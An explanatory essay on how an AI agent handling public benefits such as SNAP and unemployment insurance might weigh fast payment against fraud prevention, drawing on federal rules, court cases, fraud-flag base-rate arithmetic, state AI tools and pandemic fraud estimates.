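# How an AI agent that administers public benefits should weigh speed against fraud

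## What the agent decides and the mistakes it can make

Public benefits are payments or services that a government provides to people who meet set conditions, such as a low income, a disability or the loss of a job. Caseworkers have long used ordinary software to help decide who qualifies, and governments are now adding artificial intelligence. An AI agent for this work is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that reads applications, uses other software to look things up, and makes or proposes a decision. It can pay or deny a claim, ask the applicant for more information, or escalate the case, which means passing it to a human caseworker. It must act by a deadline, usually with some of the facts missing.

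If the agent pays quickly, it will pay some people who lied, but if it checks everything first, it will keep hungry people waiting and turn some of them away by mistake.

Much of the American argument concerns SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which many people still call food stamps. The states run it under federal rules, and recipients get the benefit each month on a card they can use in grocery stores. Roughly 36 million people receive it, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

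### From filing to appeal

Suppose a home health aide lives with her two young children and adult brother, and her employer has just halved her shifts. She can apply for benefits with only a name, an address and a signature. The federal regulation *Certification of Eligible Households* (eCFR) requires the state to get benefits to her within 30 days of filing if she qualifies. The limit drops to seven days if her gross income is under $150 a month and she has no more than $100 in cash and savings, or if her income and savings together are less than her rent and utilities. Some destitute farmworkers also qualify for the seven-day limit.

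An agent could register the application and screen it for urgency. If it misses an urgent case, the family can wait an extra 23 days. If a worker later notices the mistake, the seven-day deadline runs from the day of discovery, not the day the family applied.

The agent next decides who belongs to the household. The two children count automatically. The brother counts only if he usually buys food and cooks with the others, and if he says he does not, he must prove it. An agent can compare addresses across files, but no database records whether people buy food and cook together.

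Identity is simpler to verify. An applicant can prove it with a driver's license, a work ID, a pay stub or a birth certificate, and the state may not require one particular document. An agent reading scanned papers would have to accept the same range.

The aide is most likely to run into trouble over income. She reports her new, lower pay, but the wage records the state gets from other agencies may still show the old, higher figure. Those records count as unverified under the rules, so the state must confirm the amount and the period with her or with the source before it denies or cuts benefits because of them. An agent that noticed the mismatch would be doing its job if it asked for last month's pay stubs, but it would break the rules if it denied her based on the old figure. If her employer refuses to answer and no other proof exists, the worker sets an amount using the best information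 available.

Verification means checking an applicant's statements against documents or outside sources. She gets at least ten days to produce what the state asks for, and the state must help her if she cooperates. The state must check anything questionable that affects eligibility or the benefit amount. It may also check facts that nobody has questioned, but only for everyone in the state or a local area, never for selected households. Under the passage on home visits, fitting the profile of an error-prone household does not count as a lack of verification. So if a tool scores cases by risk, a high score can prompt a caseworker to look at a file, but on a plain reading it cannot by itself justify demanding more documents from one family than from its neighbors.

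The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, requires an interview with the applicant. Its *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* specifies that an eligibility worker conducts it, by phone or in person. The interviewer must clear up anything vague or incomplete and may not simply read the form back to her. An agent is therefore limited to scheduling the interview, sending reminders and listing points to raise. If the applicant misses the appointment, the state must notify her and may not deny her on that ground before the thirtieth day. If she hasn't got back in touch by then, the state must send a procedural denial that day, which means it denies her without having found her ineligible.

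The law requires state civil servants to make the decision, as Augusta Free Press' *USDA expands flexibility, encourages program integration in SNAP administration* notes. USDA's more recent memo, *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), lets states apply to test certification by other staff while the department reviews the civil servant requirement. The memo concerns who may be hired for the work and does not mention software.

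Software already handles many of the tasks surrounding a benefits decision. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists examples, many of them "bots" that follow fixed rules with no discretion. New Mexico's bot registers applications from people already in its system. Georgia's fills in certain renewals, flags mismatches and leaves the certification to a civil servant. Illinois's processes a household's periodic report on its own if nothing has changed. Texas goes furthest. When death records match the state's file perfectly, its bot sends a notice of adverse action, the formal warning that benefits will be cut or ended, to one-person households whose member is reported dead. A state needs USDA's approval before it uses any AI tool for SNAP, and it must describe how it would audit the tool's individual actions if someone appealed.

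Who caused a delay also affects how much the aide receives. If she caused it, she loses benefits for the month in which she applied, though she generally gets another 30 days to finish. If the state caused it, the state may not deny her because of the delay and owes her benefits back to the month of application. A delay counts as hers only if the state first did everything required of it, including asking for the missing papers and offering help. An agent that sends the requests and keeps the log therefore produces the evidence of who was at fault.

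The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires states to give a household that already receives SNAP at least ten days' notice of a cut. The notice must explain the reason in plain language and state the right to a hearing, and an agent could draft it. Recipients and new applicants both have 90 days to request a hearing, and they may read their case files beforehand. An official who had no part in the original decision must conduct the hearing, and a state-level hearing must produce a decision within 60 days. If a recipient appeals before the notice period ends, benefits normally continue, but the household must repay them if the appeal fails. The aide is a new applicant, so she has no benefits to continue. If the state wrongly denies her on day 30 and she appeals that day, she could get her first food money around day 100, even if every deadline is met.

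### Five outcomes that get confused

The aide's case can go wrong in several ways. If the agent trusted the old wage record and refused her, that would be a false denial. If she deliberately deceived the agency to get money, say by hiding a second job, that would be a fraudulent payout. She would receive an honest overpayment if her shifts came back and she misunderstood when to report it, or if a caseworker mistyped her pay. She would get an underpayment if the agent overlooked a deduction for her rent. If the agent reached the right answer on day 50, the error would be delay, which a later payment can't fully repair because she would have needed the money for food while she waited.

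An improper payment is money paid in the wrong amount or to the wrong person. The term covers fraudulent payouts, honest overpayments and underpayments. The national SNAP payment error rate, which includes improper payments but not wrongful denials, was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake.

Most of the 10.62 percent is not fraud. The Michigan health department's page *SNAP Payment Error Rate* calls most payment errors unintentional and traces them to miscalculated income or expenses, gaps in gathering proof, poor documentation, misapplied policy and data entry mistakes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also separates intentional violations from inadvertent household errors and agency errors when it classifies overpayment claims. Only intentional violations involve deceit, and a family can owe money back because a caseworker miscalculated its benefits.

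Public debate still confuses payment errors with fraud. The Trump administration has described SNAP payment errors as fraud, waste and abuse, which anti-hunger advocates call misleading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026). In a single hearing, David Knezek, the Michigan department's chief operating officer, told state senators that a new AI tool would target the cases with the highest likelihood of payment error, and then that it would target those "most likely for fraud," according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The difference matters because an arithmetic slip should lead to a corrected sum, whereas a finding of deliberate fraud can disqualify the person who committed it from SNAP.

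### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Fraud detection is also difficult because fraud is rare. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 applications, 2 percent are fraudulent, and quite a good detector catches 90 percent of the frauds but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest applications.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
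| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged applications, or 27 percent, are fraudulent, and the other 4,900 come from people who did nothing wrong. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the detector as 95 percent accurate, because it sorts 94,900 of the 100,000 applications correctly.

If *p* is the share of applications that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest applications that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Raising *d* to 100 percent barely increases this share, to 29 percent. Cutting *f* from 5 percent to 1 percent instead increases it to 65 percent. If fraud is rarer than assumed, at half a percent of applications, only 8 percent of the original detector's flags are correct. The false-flag rate, *f*, is therefore the first number to ask for about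 any such tool.

Real fraud detectors may well do worse. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that because fraud is rare, programmers lack good data, and their tools produce many false positives and false negatives.

The harm from the 4,900 wrong flags depends on what follows a flag. If a flag moves a file up a caseworker's pile, some honest families wait longer. If it triggers a denial, the state refuses 4,900 honest applicants to stop 1,800 frauds. Most of those 4,900 refusals will be false denials unless many of the applicants were ineligible for some other reason.

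### What states use in late 2026

States have a financial reason to buy these tools now. Under the 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must pay 5 to 15 percent of the cost of SNAP benefits, which the federal government has covered in full. The charge begins in October 2027 (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*).

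Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), checks a case for errors and inconsistencies before a worker approves it. It combines rule-based indicators with AI running on Google's Vertex AI platform. Knezek told the senators in March 2026 that MiCARA had done 17,500 reviews in three months. He also cited $150,000 in potential payment errors, but accounts differ on how many reviews that sum covers. Blake reports it alongside the 17,500 reviews, which would make it less than $9 a review. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links it to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 each. Nobody has published how many of the potential errors turned out to be real.

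The department says its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. It has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, which is the *f* in the formula above. In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, a civil rights group, filed a records request, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), for the tool's error rates, including those for applicants with limited English, and any record of federal approval. The group also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. It cited MiDAS, the state's earlier unemployment system, which wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

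Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the analytics company SAS that gives each potential error in the caseload a risk score, so that workers can check the most likely errors first. SAS markets it as a tool against both human mistakes and deliberate fraud, and says it helped Nevada's caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says that no case has been wrongly denied or delayed as a result, but that claim is only as reliable as the state's search for wrongful denials. West Virginia has paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Officials in both states say that caseworkers make the decisions.

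Florida's plans are less settled. Its legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor that would use machine learning to review eligibility decisions and bring the state's error rate, just over 15 percent in 2024, below 6 percent. Garcia points out in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families* that the five-sentence provision leaves open whether the software would only flag cases for a person or could decide them itself. The legislature also cut a request for nearly $50 million to modernize the system that processes the applications.

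The tools in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia flag or rank cases, but they don't work through an application and propose an outcome as an agent would. The closest example of such an agent is a system for energy aid, which the company Promise describes in *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster* (Rachapudi and Knospe). A language model reads the income documents and applies the program's rules. Conventional code does the arithmetic, so the model can't change the result by adding up pay incorrectly. Human reviewers validate the straightforward cases and take over the complex and borderline ones.

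Promise reports that the agent handles a case in under two minutes, while a reviewer takes five to ten, and that its precision is above 96 percent, against about 90 percent for people. It also says the agent sped up approvals for nearly 14,000 applicants in its first month. These are the company's own figures, and it names no agency that could confirm them. The 14,000 includes cases where the agent flagged missing documents or passed the file to a person. Precision usually means the share of positive findings that are correct. If Promise counts approvals as positive findings, the figure doesn't measure how often the agent failed to approve eligible families.

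There are four main positions on how an agent with more authority than this should choose. The first is to pay quickly and check afterwards, because a family cannot postpone eating and the state can often correct a payment later. The second is to verify before paying, because money that reaches a fraudster is hard to get back. The third is to let the agent approve applications but leave every denial and finding of fraud to a person. The fourth is to rate how harmful each kind of mistake would be, estimate how likely each is in the case at hand, and take the action with the lowest expected harm.

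## The case for paying quickly and checking afterwards

The home health aide has to buy food this week whether or not the state has finished reviewing her file. People who want agencies to pay first therefore consider a late payment a partial denial. They think it is a worse mistake than an overpayment, which the state can ask her to return.

The best-known statement of this argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. New York City had been stopping people's welfare payments and holding a full hearing only afterwards. The justices ordered it to hold a hearing first, because a wrong decision could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits." They accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never recover the money, since such poor people have little a court could seize. Unlike the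 popular version of the argument, theirs therefore didn't depend on getting the money back.

The justices also ruled for workers in an unemployment insurance case, *California Human Resources Dept. v. Java* (1971). California suspended a worker's benefits whenever the former employer appealed, typically for seven weeks, when the average spell of unemployment in the state lasted about nine. Chief Justice Warren Burger described Congress's aim as "getting money into the pocket of the unemployed worker" as early as administrators could manage. Both rulings, however, protect people whom an agency had already found eligible. The aide is a new applicant, so neither ruling requires a state to pay her before deciding her claim.

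Advocates in Pennsylvania wanted to cover new applicants too. In 2021 the Philadelphia Unemployment Project proposed that the state pay anyone whose eligibility it had not decided within 21 days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands of Pennsylvanians are still waiting for jobless benefits* (2021). The group's director, John Dodds, granted that in normal times a state should decide first and pay afterwards, but said the labor department "has no solution to the massive numbers without income." Joseph Hohenstein, a state legislator, compared the plan to emergency food stamps. The department replied that the plan would create a compliance problem under federal law and could cause large overpayments. Its spokesperson also said that unemployment benefits are not designed for people who need money immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the *Java* decision.

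The department's better argument was that fraudsters had filed most of the roughly 289,000 claims unpaid that May. Claims still open after three weeks are unrepresentative because they include the ones that officials looked at and could not clear. A rule that pays every claim still open on day 22 would pay those too, so it needs at least an identity check before payment.

In *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on spending, blamed the program's design for putting fraud prevention ahead of paying eligible workers, because employers fund the benefits and want to contain the cost, while federal overseers press the state to avoid errors. The office estimated that fraud normally affects less than 1 percent of claims and doubted that long reviews prevent much more of it. It attributed the surge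 in stolen-identity claims during the pandemic, which the next section covers, to a temporary federal program. One of its proposals, which would suit an agent well, is for the state to stop asking workers for wage histories it already holds, make the first payment from its own records and recalculate later.

### What waiting costs

Late payment is still common. New York paid 64 percent of eligible unemployed people within 21 days in the first half of 2025, against a federal benchmark of 87 percent, according to New York Focus' *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’* (2025). Anti-fraud checks cause some of the worst delays. During the pandemic, California froze 1.1 million claims it had flagged as possibly fraudulent, without warning the claimants. The Legislative Analyst’s Office (2022) reported that more than half of these claims, over 600,000, were legitimate, but those claimants missed weeks of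 payments before they could unfreeze their accounts.

Some people die or go bankrupt while waiting for a decision on disability benefits. For *Social Security Disability* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, matched the records of people appealing a denial against death and bankruptcy records. It found that 109,725 people died before a final decision on appeals filed in fiscal years 2008 through 2019, or about 1.2 percent of those who appealed. From 2014 through 2019, about 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy while they waited. For claims filed in 2015, the median time from the claim to the end of the appeal was 839 days.

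GAO did not test whether waiting caused any of these deaths or bankruptcies, and there are reasons not to assume it did. Disability applicants are often seriously ill. People waiting for a hearing died at about two and a half times the rate of the general adult population, but at only about a quarter of the rate of people whom Social Security had approved within the previous two years. Another 90,000 applicants went bankrupt after their final decision, so the risk of bankruptcy may not be particular to the waiting period. The counts are better evidence of how often help comes too late than of harm caused by waiting. About 45 percent of those who went bankrupt while waiting, more than 21,000 people, later won their benefits.

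*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) isolates the effect of delay on how much disability applicants later work. Within each local office, Social Security assigns applicants to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are slower than others. The slower examiners were no more likely to deny a claim, so if their applicants worked less in later years, the delay was the likely reason.

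Among people who won benefits on their first application, each extra month of processing cut the share employed in later years by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, a relative drop of 4 to 5 percent, and cut annual earnings by $130 to $240. The employment effect was still present six years after they applied, even though back pay had made up nearly all the benefits they had missed.

That is good evidence that a late payment doesn't undo the harm of a delay, but weaker evidence for paying before checking. Applicants have to stay mostly out of work while they wait, because earning too much would disqualify them, and Autor and his co-authors suspect that their skills fade as a result. Provisional payments would leave that reason not to work in place until the decision, so a faster decision would help applicants more. The researchers also found no significant effect when the decision came within five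 months of the start of the disability, a period for which the program pays nothing. Delay harms a family without groceries from the start, but neither GAO nor Autor and his co-authors measured hunger or missed rent.

### Paying before the checks are finished

Several programs already pay on incomplete information. Each has something that stands in for the missing check and limits the loss.

Expedited service, the seven-day version of SNAP, limits how long a household can receive benefits before its documents are checked. Connecticut tells its workers that they must verify only identity before paying. Maryland requires its local offices to make reasonable efforts to check the rest, but forbids them to miss the deadline solely because that proof is missing. Workers collect the remaining documents afterwards. Under Oregon's rule *OAR 461-115-0690*, a household that never sends them loses eligibility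 at the end of the month in which it applied, or at the end of the next month if it applied after the 15th. The state therefore risks one or two months of benefits on each household.

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, has a similar arrangement called presumptive eligibility. A hospital can enroll a patient immediately based on the income and household size she reports, and the temporary coverage lapses unless she files a full application, which the state checks. After a disaster, the Federal Emergency Management Agency can pay a small fixed sum for food and other urgent needs once it has confirmed who the applicant is and where she lives. It still examines the damage before paying for repairs.

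Oregon used a different safeguard in 2020, when reviews of disputed unemployment claims were taking 16 weeks. *Oregon will pay some unemployment claims before final approval* (Davidson, 2020) describes Benefits While You Wait, a program under which the state began paying regular benefits during the review to people who would probably qualify for a temporary pandemic program if their regular claim failed. If the claim did fail, the state could usually move them to the pandemic program. Almost 6,000 people in the queue had already applied to both. An agent could apply the same test widely. Before it delays a payment over an open question, it should work out whether any likely answer would leave the person owed nothing.

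Since July 2021, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) has made "conditional payments" to people whose eligibility comes into question after they have received at least one payment. The policy resulted from a lawsuit by the Center for Workers' Rights, whose lawyer, Michael Rubin, said he knew of no other state that a lawsuit had forced to do this (KTVU, *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*). Under EDD's *Notice of Class Action Settlement*, payments continue if the question concerns only past weeks. For current or future weeks, EDD must pay if it has not decided by the end of the following week. It may still withhold money from anyone who is fully employed or reports too much income, is serving a penalty for a false statement, is already disqualified, or owes for an earlier overpayment.

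EDD must also tell the claimant why it is reviewing the case, how to send information and that she may have to repay the money. KQED's *Still Waiting for Unemployment?* reports that Daniela Urban, the center's director, expected the payments to relieve the agency as well as the claimants. In about a week that July, EDD staff answered 248,165 of more than 3 million calls, and many callers only wanted to know where their money was. Delays add to the agency's work in this way, so an AI agent that shortened the queue would also reduce the number of people calling about it.

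In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for households on low incomes, normally wait about five weeks for their first payment. They can ask for an advance, which is a loan, once the government has confirmed their identity, and it checks the full claim afterwards. Fraudsters exploited this at first. In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the top official at the Department for Work and Pensions cites an earlier estimate of 100,000 fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million (Schofield, 2025). For 2024/25 the department's estimate was between zero and £60 million. It infers that range from its wider fraud statistics because it doesn't check a random sample of advances.

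Machine learning contributed little to the fall in losses. A model that flags risky requests for advances led staff to reject about 7,000 of them and directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department has since admitted the model needs retraining. Schofield credits the department's other controls with preventing far more fraud. Britain thus reduced the losses while still paying advances.

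### Getting the money back

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the state can recover what it overpays. In *Java*, California's lawyer told the justices that the state got back about 65 percent of the money it paid in error, mostly by deducting it from later unemployment claims. That figure is more than half a century old, and recent British numbers look far worse. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending in 2026. It recovered about £1.2 billion, or 12 percent.

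The British comparison is a little unfair to provisional payments. DWP checks a sample of claims and scales up the result, so it never identifies many of the people it overpaid and cannot bill them. An agency that pays provisionally knows whom it paid and which facts were still unproven, so it should recover more than 12 percent. But it will have trouble recovering money from the people it most wants to catch. Deducting a debt from future benefits works for an honest worker who loses another job and claims again, but not for a thief who used a stolen identity and disappeared.

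The burden of repayment falls heavily on honest people. In May 2026 about 32 percent of Universal Credit households were repaying an advance, at an average of £35 a month, according to DWP's *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* (2026). Some of those advances were for later needs rather than the wait for a first payment. Many of the borrowers had done nothing wrong and had needed money sooner than the system would pay it. The government caps most deductions at 15 percent of the basic allowance, and 21 percent of households were at the cap. Within the cap, advances are normally deducted before rent and energy arrears.

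People can also be told to repay benefits long after they have spent them. The California settlement covered people who received repayment demands more than a year after their benefit year ended, although EDD had not found that they committed fraud or hid anything. EDD denied breaking the law but agreed to cancel the demands and refund what people had paid, minus any other overpayments they still owed.

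States can forgive such debts. California waives repayment if the claimant was not at fault and repaying would cause hardship. Oregon was stricter when it launched Benefits While You Wait, and a claimant who gave wrong information by honest mistake could still count as at fault and have to repay. A state does not recover the debts it forgives, so an advocate of paying first can't promise both full recovery and gentle treatment of honest people. The more defensible version of the view keeps the provisional payment small, stops it soon if proof never comes, and writes off honest mistakes as a cost of paying on time. Expedited SNAP and the reasoning in Goldberg both come close to that.

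### What the agent would do at the deadline

Suppose the aide qualifies for the seven-day track, and on day seven her pay stubs are still missing. An agent following this view would check that someone had confirmed her identity and that she would qualify if her statements were true. It would then prepare the payment and list the pay stubs as proof to collect later. It would ask her about the old wage record but would not hold the payment because of it. Under current SNAP law, a civil servant would still have to interview her and approve the payment.

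The same agent would also pay by default in ordinary 30-day cases, which would require a rule change because only the seven-day track allows proof to be postponed. It would withhold payment and pass the case to a caseworker if it could not confirm the applicant's identity, if her own answers made her ineligible, or if she was already disqualified. With the payment, it would send a plain notice of what proof was missing, when the benefits would stop without it, and whether she might have to repay them.

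The second deadline is harder to handle. If the pay stubs never come, the agent stops the next payment, and an eligible family that missed a letter loses its food money in month two instead of month one. To prevent that, the agent has to use the extra weeks to call the aide, contact her employer and look for newer wage records.

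## The case for verifying before paying

If the aide turns out to be ineligible, a provisional payment costs the state a month or two of food benefits. People who want agencies to verify first worry more about a thief who applies under 500 stolen names. Expedited SNAP limits the loss on each household, but this thief looks to the state like 500 households, each of which could collect a first payment.

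Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, tend to favor verifying first, as do many auditors and legislators. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Estimates Double*, Representative Jason Smith and Senator Mike Crapo requested the main estimate of pandemic unemployment fraud and called for action when it came out. On its *Insights* page in August 2026, the Program Integrity Alliance welcomed the Justice Department's new National Fraud Detection Center but argued that the government needs a national system to stop fraudulent payments before they go out.

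Fraud is a greater worry when an AI agent reviews applications, because the agent applies much the same judgment to every file. A fake application that works once will probably keep working until someone changes the agent. When a caseworker approves a fake, the program loses one payment, and a colleague may catch the next one.

### How thieves robbed the unemployment system

The pandemic is the best example. When businesses closed in 2020, record numbers of people claimed unemployment benefits, and Congress created four emergency programs during the crisis. According to GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding*, this demand and the pressure to respond quickly made an already weak system easier to defraud.

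One of the new programs, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered self-employed and gig workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance mostly leaves out. A state normally checks a claim against the wages an employer has reported, and the employer can object if the claim is false. These workers had no employer to confirm their claims, and at first the program let them certify for themselves that they had lost work because of the virus. Congress didn't require proof of past work until the end of December 2020.

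A thief who had a stranger's name, birth date and Social Security number could file a claim online as, for example, a self-employed house painter. The state had no wage record to contradict the claim. It also had many real claimants waiting and was under pressure from federal standards to pay them within weeks. Once the money arrived, the thief could use the same Social Security number in another state, often without either state noticing.

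In October 2026, five years after the program closed, a court sentenced a Pennsylvania man to ten years in prison for filing more than 500 such applications with stolen identities, Newsroom America reports. He must repay almost $3.2 million, or about $6,000 an application.

The most careful estimate of the total, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), puts fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all the unemployment benefits that states paid. GAO checked the recipients of a sample of payments against other federal databases. It flagged payments to people listed as dead and payments with several signs of fraud, according to The Washington Times (2023), and extrapolated to the whole system. The range includes a 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

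GAO had published a cruder figure of more than $60 billion earlier in 2023. GAO calculated it by applying the low end of the Labor Department's fraud rate for the regular program to pandemic spending, as *Unemployment Insurance* explains. That rate was probably too low for a program that relied on people's word, because the regular program still had employers to contradict false claims. Some outside experts guessed $400 billion.

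The Labor Department objected to GAO's sampling and said the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud," according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). GAO disagreed, citing its several data sources and validity checks. The objection deserves some weight, because a confidence interval doesn't correct the estimate if many of the flagged recipients were honest people with messy records, and more than half of the claims California froze as suspicious were legitimate. But even if fraud were only half of GAO's lower figure, it would total $50 billion.

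By spring 2023, states had formally identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion of it, or 23 percent. They had recovered 11 percent of other overpayments, which they may forgive if the debt was honest. But $1.2 billion is only about 1 percent of the fraud GAO estimated, largely because states never caught most of the fraudsters.

### Britain's final accounting

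Britain lost money in a similar way, though mostly through programs other than benefits. Tom Hayhoe, the commissioner the government appointed to pursue the losses, put fraud and error at £10.9 billion in his final accounting, HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025). The government had recovered £1.8 billion of that, or about 17 percent. The *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) adds that the true loss is probably higher. The government has extended the time limit for civil claims over Covid fraud from six years to twelve.

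The £10.9 billion is about 3 percent of what Britain spent on the pandemic, a much smaller share than GAO found in American unemployment insurance. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the British total covers medical equipment and business loans as well as payments to workers. About £5 billion of the £10.9 billion came from support for furloughed and self-employed workers, according to AGCC's *Most of £11bn Covid fraud scheme beyond recovery, report finds*.

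The "Bounce Back" loans to small firms are the clearest example of a missing check. Firms certified their own eligibility, and banks had little reason to be careful because the government guaranteed the full value of the loans. The banks had lent two thirds of the money before they started sharing data to catch firms that borrowed twice.

Hayhoe accepted that speed sometimes justified a high risk of fraud in the first weeks. He mainly criticized officials for leaving weak controls in place long after the initial crisis. When a minister ordered a program to go ahead despite the risk, departments often treated the matter as settled. He proposed that such orders lapse unless ministers renew them every four months, and the government accepted only part of the idea. An agency could apply the same rule to an AI agent. If officials loosen the agent's checks during an emergency, the old settings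 should return on a fixed date unless someone decides otherwise.

The pandemic is a strong argument for confirming the aide's identity before paying her, but a much weaker one for making her wait while she looks for a pay stub. The American thieves succeeded because states paid people without confirming who they were, and the pay-first agent in the last section would check identity too.

### Four kinds of thief

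Pay stubs and interviews can catch applicants who lie about their own circumstances, but those applicants account for little confirmed fraud. Hager (2026), in *Scammers Steal SNAP Benefits With Skimmers, but Congress Won’t Act*, puts SNAP recipients' proven violations at $64 million a year, or about 0.08 percent of benefits. The true total must be higher, since that figure counts only the cases that officials confirmed, but nobody knows by how much.

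Identity thieves are harder to stop with paperwork. Someone who invents an applicant can also invent her pay stubs, and may produce tidier documents than a real home health aide would. Asking for more documents then burdens the honest applicant more than the thief. Checking that the person applying is the person named on the form works better.

Some of the largest frauds are committed by providers and involve no false application from a family. Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota nonprofit, collected public money for children's meals, many of which were never served. Prosecutors allege that more than $250 million was stolen, and the government had recovered only about $75 million by early 2025. By July 2026, courts had convicted 69 of the 80 people indicted.

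Minnesota officials noticed implausible meal claims as early as 2019. When they later held up the group's applications, the group sued and accused them of discrimination, and payments continued until the FBI raided it in January 2022. Stricter checks on families would not have stopped this fraud. An agent could have helped if officials had used it to check the invoices, by comparing meals billed with the number of children living nearby. Officials would still have had to act on what it found.

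The fourth group steals from recipients. Criminals attach devices to store card readers, copy the data from people's SNAP cards and spend the benefits before the owners can. Hager reports that they took $470 million from more than 990,000 households in 2025, or roughly $475 each. The figure comes from Propel, a company whose app shows recipients their balances, because the federal government no longer tracks how often this happens. Over three months, one crew tied to a Romanian syndicate spent at least $305,000 of stolen benefits on energy drinks, which it resold.

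Card thieves took about seven times as much as recipients are known to have obtained by fraud, although the theft figure is an estimate and the recipient figure covers confirmed cases from an earlier year. All the robbed households had already passed the state's eligibility checks. Most SNAP cards still use magnetic stripes, and Government Executive (2026) attributes the thefts largely to the lack of chips.

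GAO notes that benefits stolen since December 21, 2024 do not qualify for replacement, so victims now bear the loss. *How SNAP Theft Happens* (Garibay and Hager, 2026) describes a mother in Beaumont, Texas, who found her card empty the day after her $530 for the month arrived. Her account showed purchases in Illinois, Minnesota and California on a single day. Software that monitored card transactions could have spotted that pattern without requiring any documents from her.

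### Does visible fraud cost a program its support?

Many supporters of verification also fear that fraud will turn the public against benefits. GAO warns that improper payments "erode public trust in government." A legislature that loses confidence in a program can cut it for everyone.

Minnesota offers some support for this fear. In December 2025, with the meals case still in the news, a video alleging fraud at the state's day care centers went viral, and the federal government froze all its child care payments to Minnesota. The video contained limited evidence, and state officials who visited the centers found children at every one. Families' child care aid became less secure because people believed there was fraud, whether or not there was any at those centers.

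It is unclear how much public trust an agency can gain by checking applicants more strictly. Vice President JD Vance has spoken of SNAP recipients who own Lamborghinis, although confirmed recipient fraud is less than 0.1 percent of benefits. Denying more people might reduce fraud without changing the impression that such stories create.

### Checks that cost the applicant no time

Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer at the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, said in September 2026 that criminals are turning to AI to commit fraud as the government turns to it to fight fraud (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). His office told Congress in July 2023 that thieves had already used a chatbot to steal benefits (ThinkAdvisor, 2023, *An AI Chatbot Duped Social Security Staffers. The SSA Has Taken Notice*).

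If AI makes a convincing pay stub nearly free to produce, a pay stub is weaker evidence than it used to be. Records that the government or another state already holds are harder for a thief to alter. Record matching means comparing an application with those records before paying, and the applicant doesn't have to do anything unless something conflicts.

The Labor Department's inspector general searched pandemic unemployment payments for four warning signs and found $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments between March 2020 and April 2022. Straight Arrow News' *$45.6 billion in COVID-19 unemployment payments identified potentially fraudulent* gives the breakdown. Each warning sign suggests a check that a state could run before it pays:

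| Warning sign | Payments | Check before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in several states | $29.0 billion | Compare claims across states |
| Suspicious email address | $16.3 billion | Look for odd or shared contact details |
| Federal prisoner | $0.27 billion | Compare with prison records |
| Dead person | $0.14 billion | Compare with death records |

Almost two thirds of the money involves claims in several states, which no state can detect from its own files. Claims involving dead people and prisoners together account for less than 1 percent.

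A match still only justifies investigating a claim. When the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (2025) followed up on the suspicious email addresses in ten states, the states confirmed that some of those claimants had committed fraud. The department also funds the Integrity Data Hub, a national matching system for unemployment claims run by an association of state workforce agencies. According to The Dallas Express, the department hadn't tracked the hub's results, so it couldn't tell the inspector general whether the hub had prevented any fraud.

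Five states began a pilot in 2013 to find people receiving SNAP food benefits in more than one state. Fewer than 0.2 percent of participants received duplicate benefits, and fraud was "very rare" even among them, according to Route Fifty's *States Must Plug Into Federal Antifraud System for Food Aid* (2022). A family that moves and applies in its new state before the old one closes its case would count as a duplicate without having lied.

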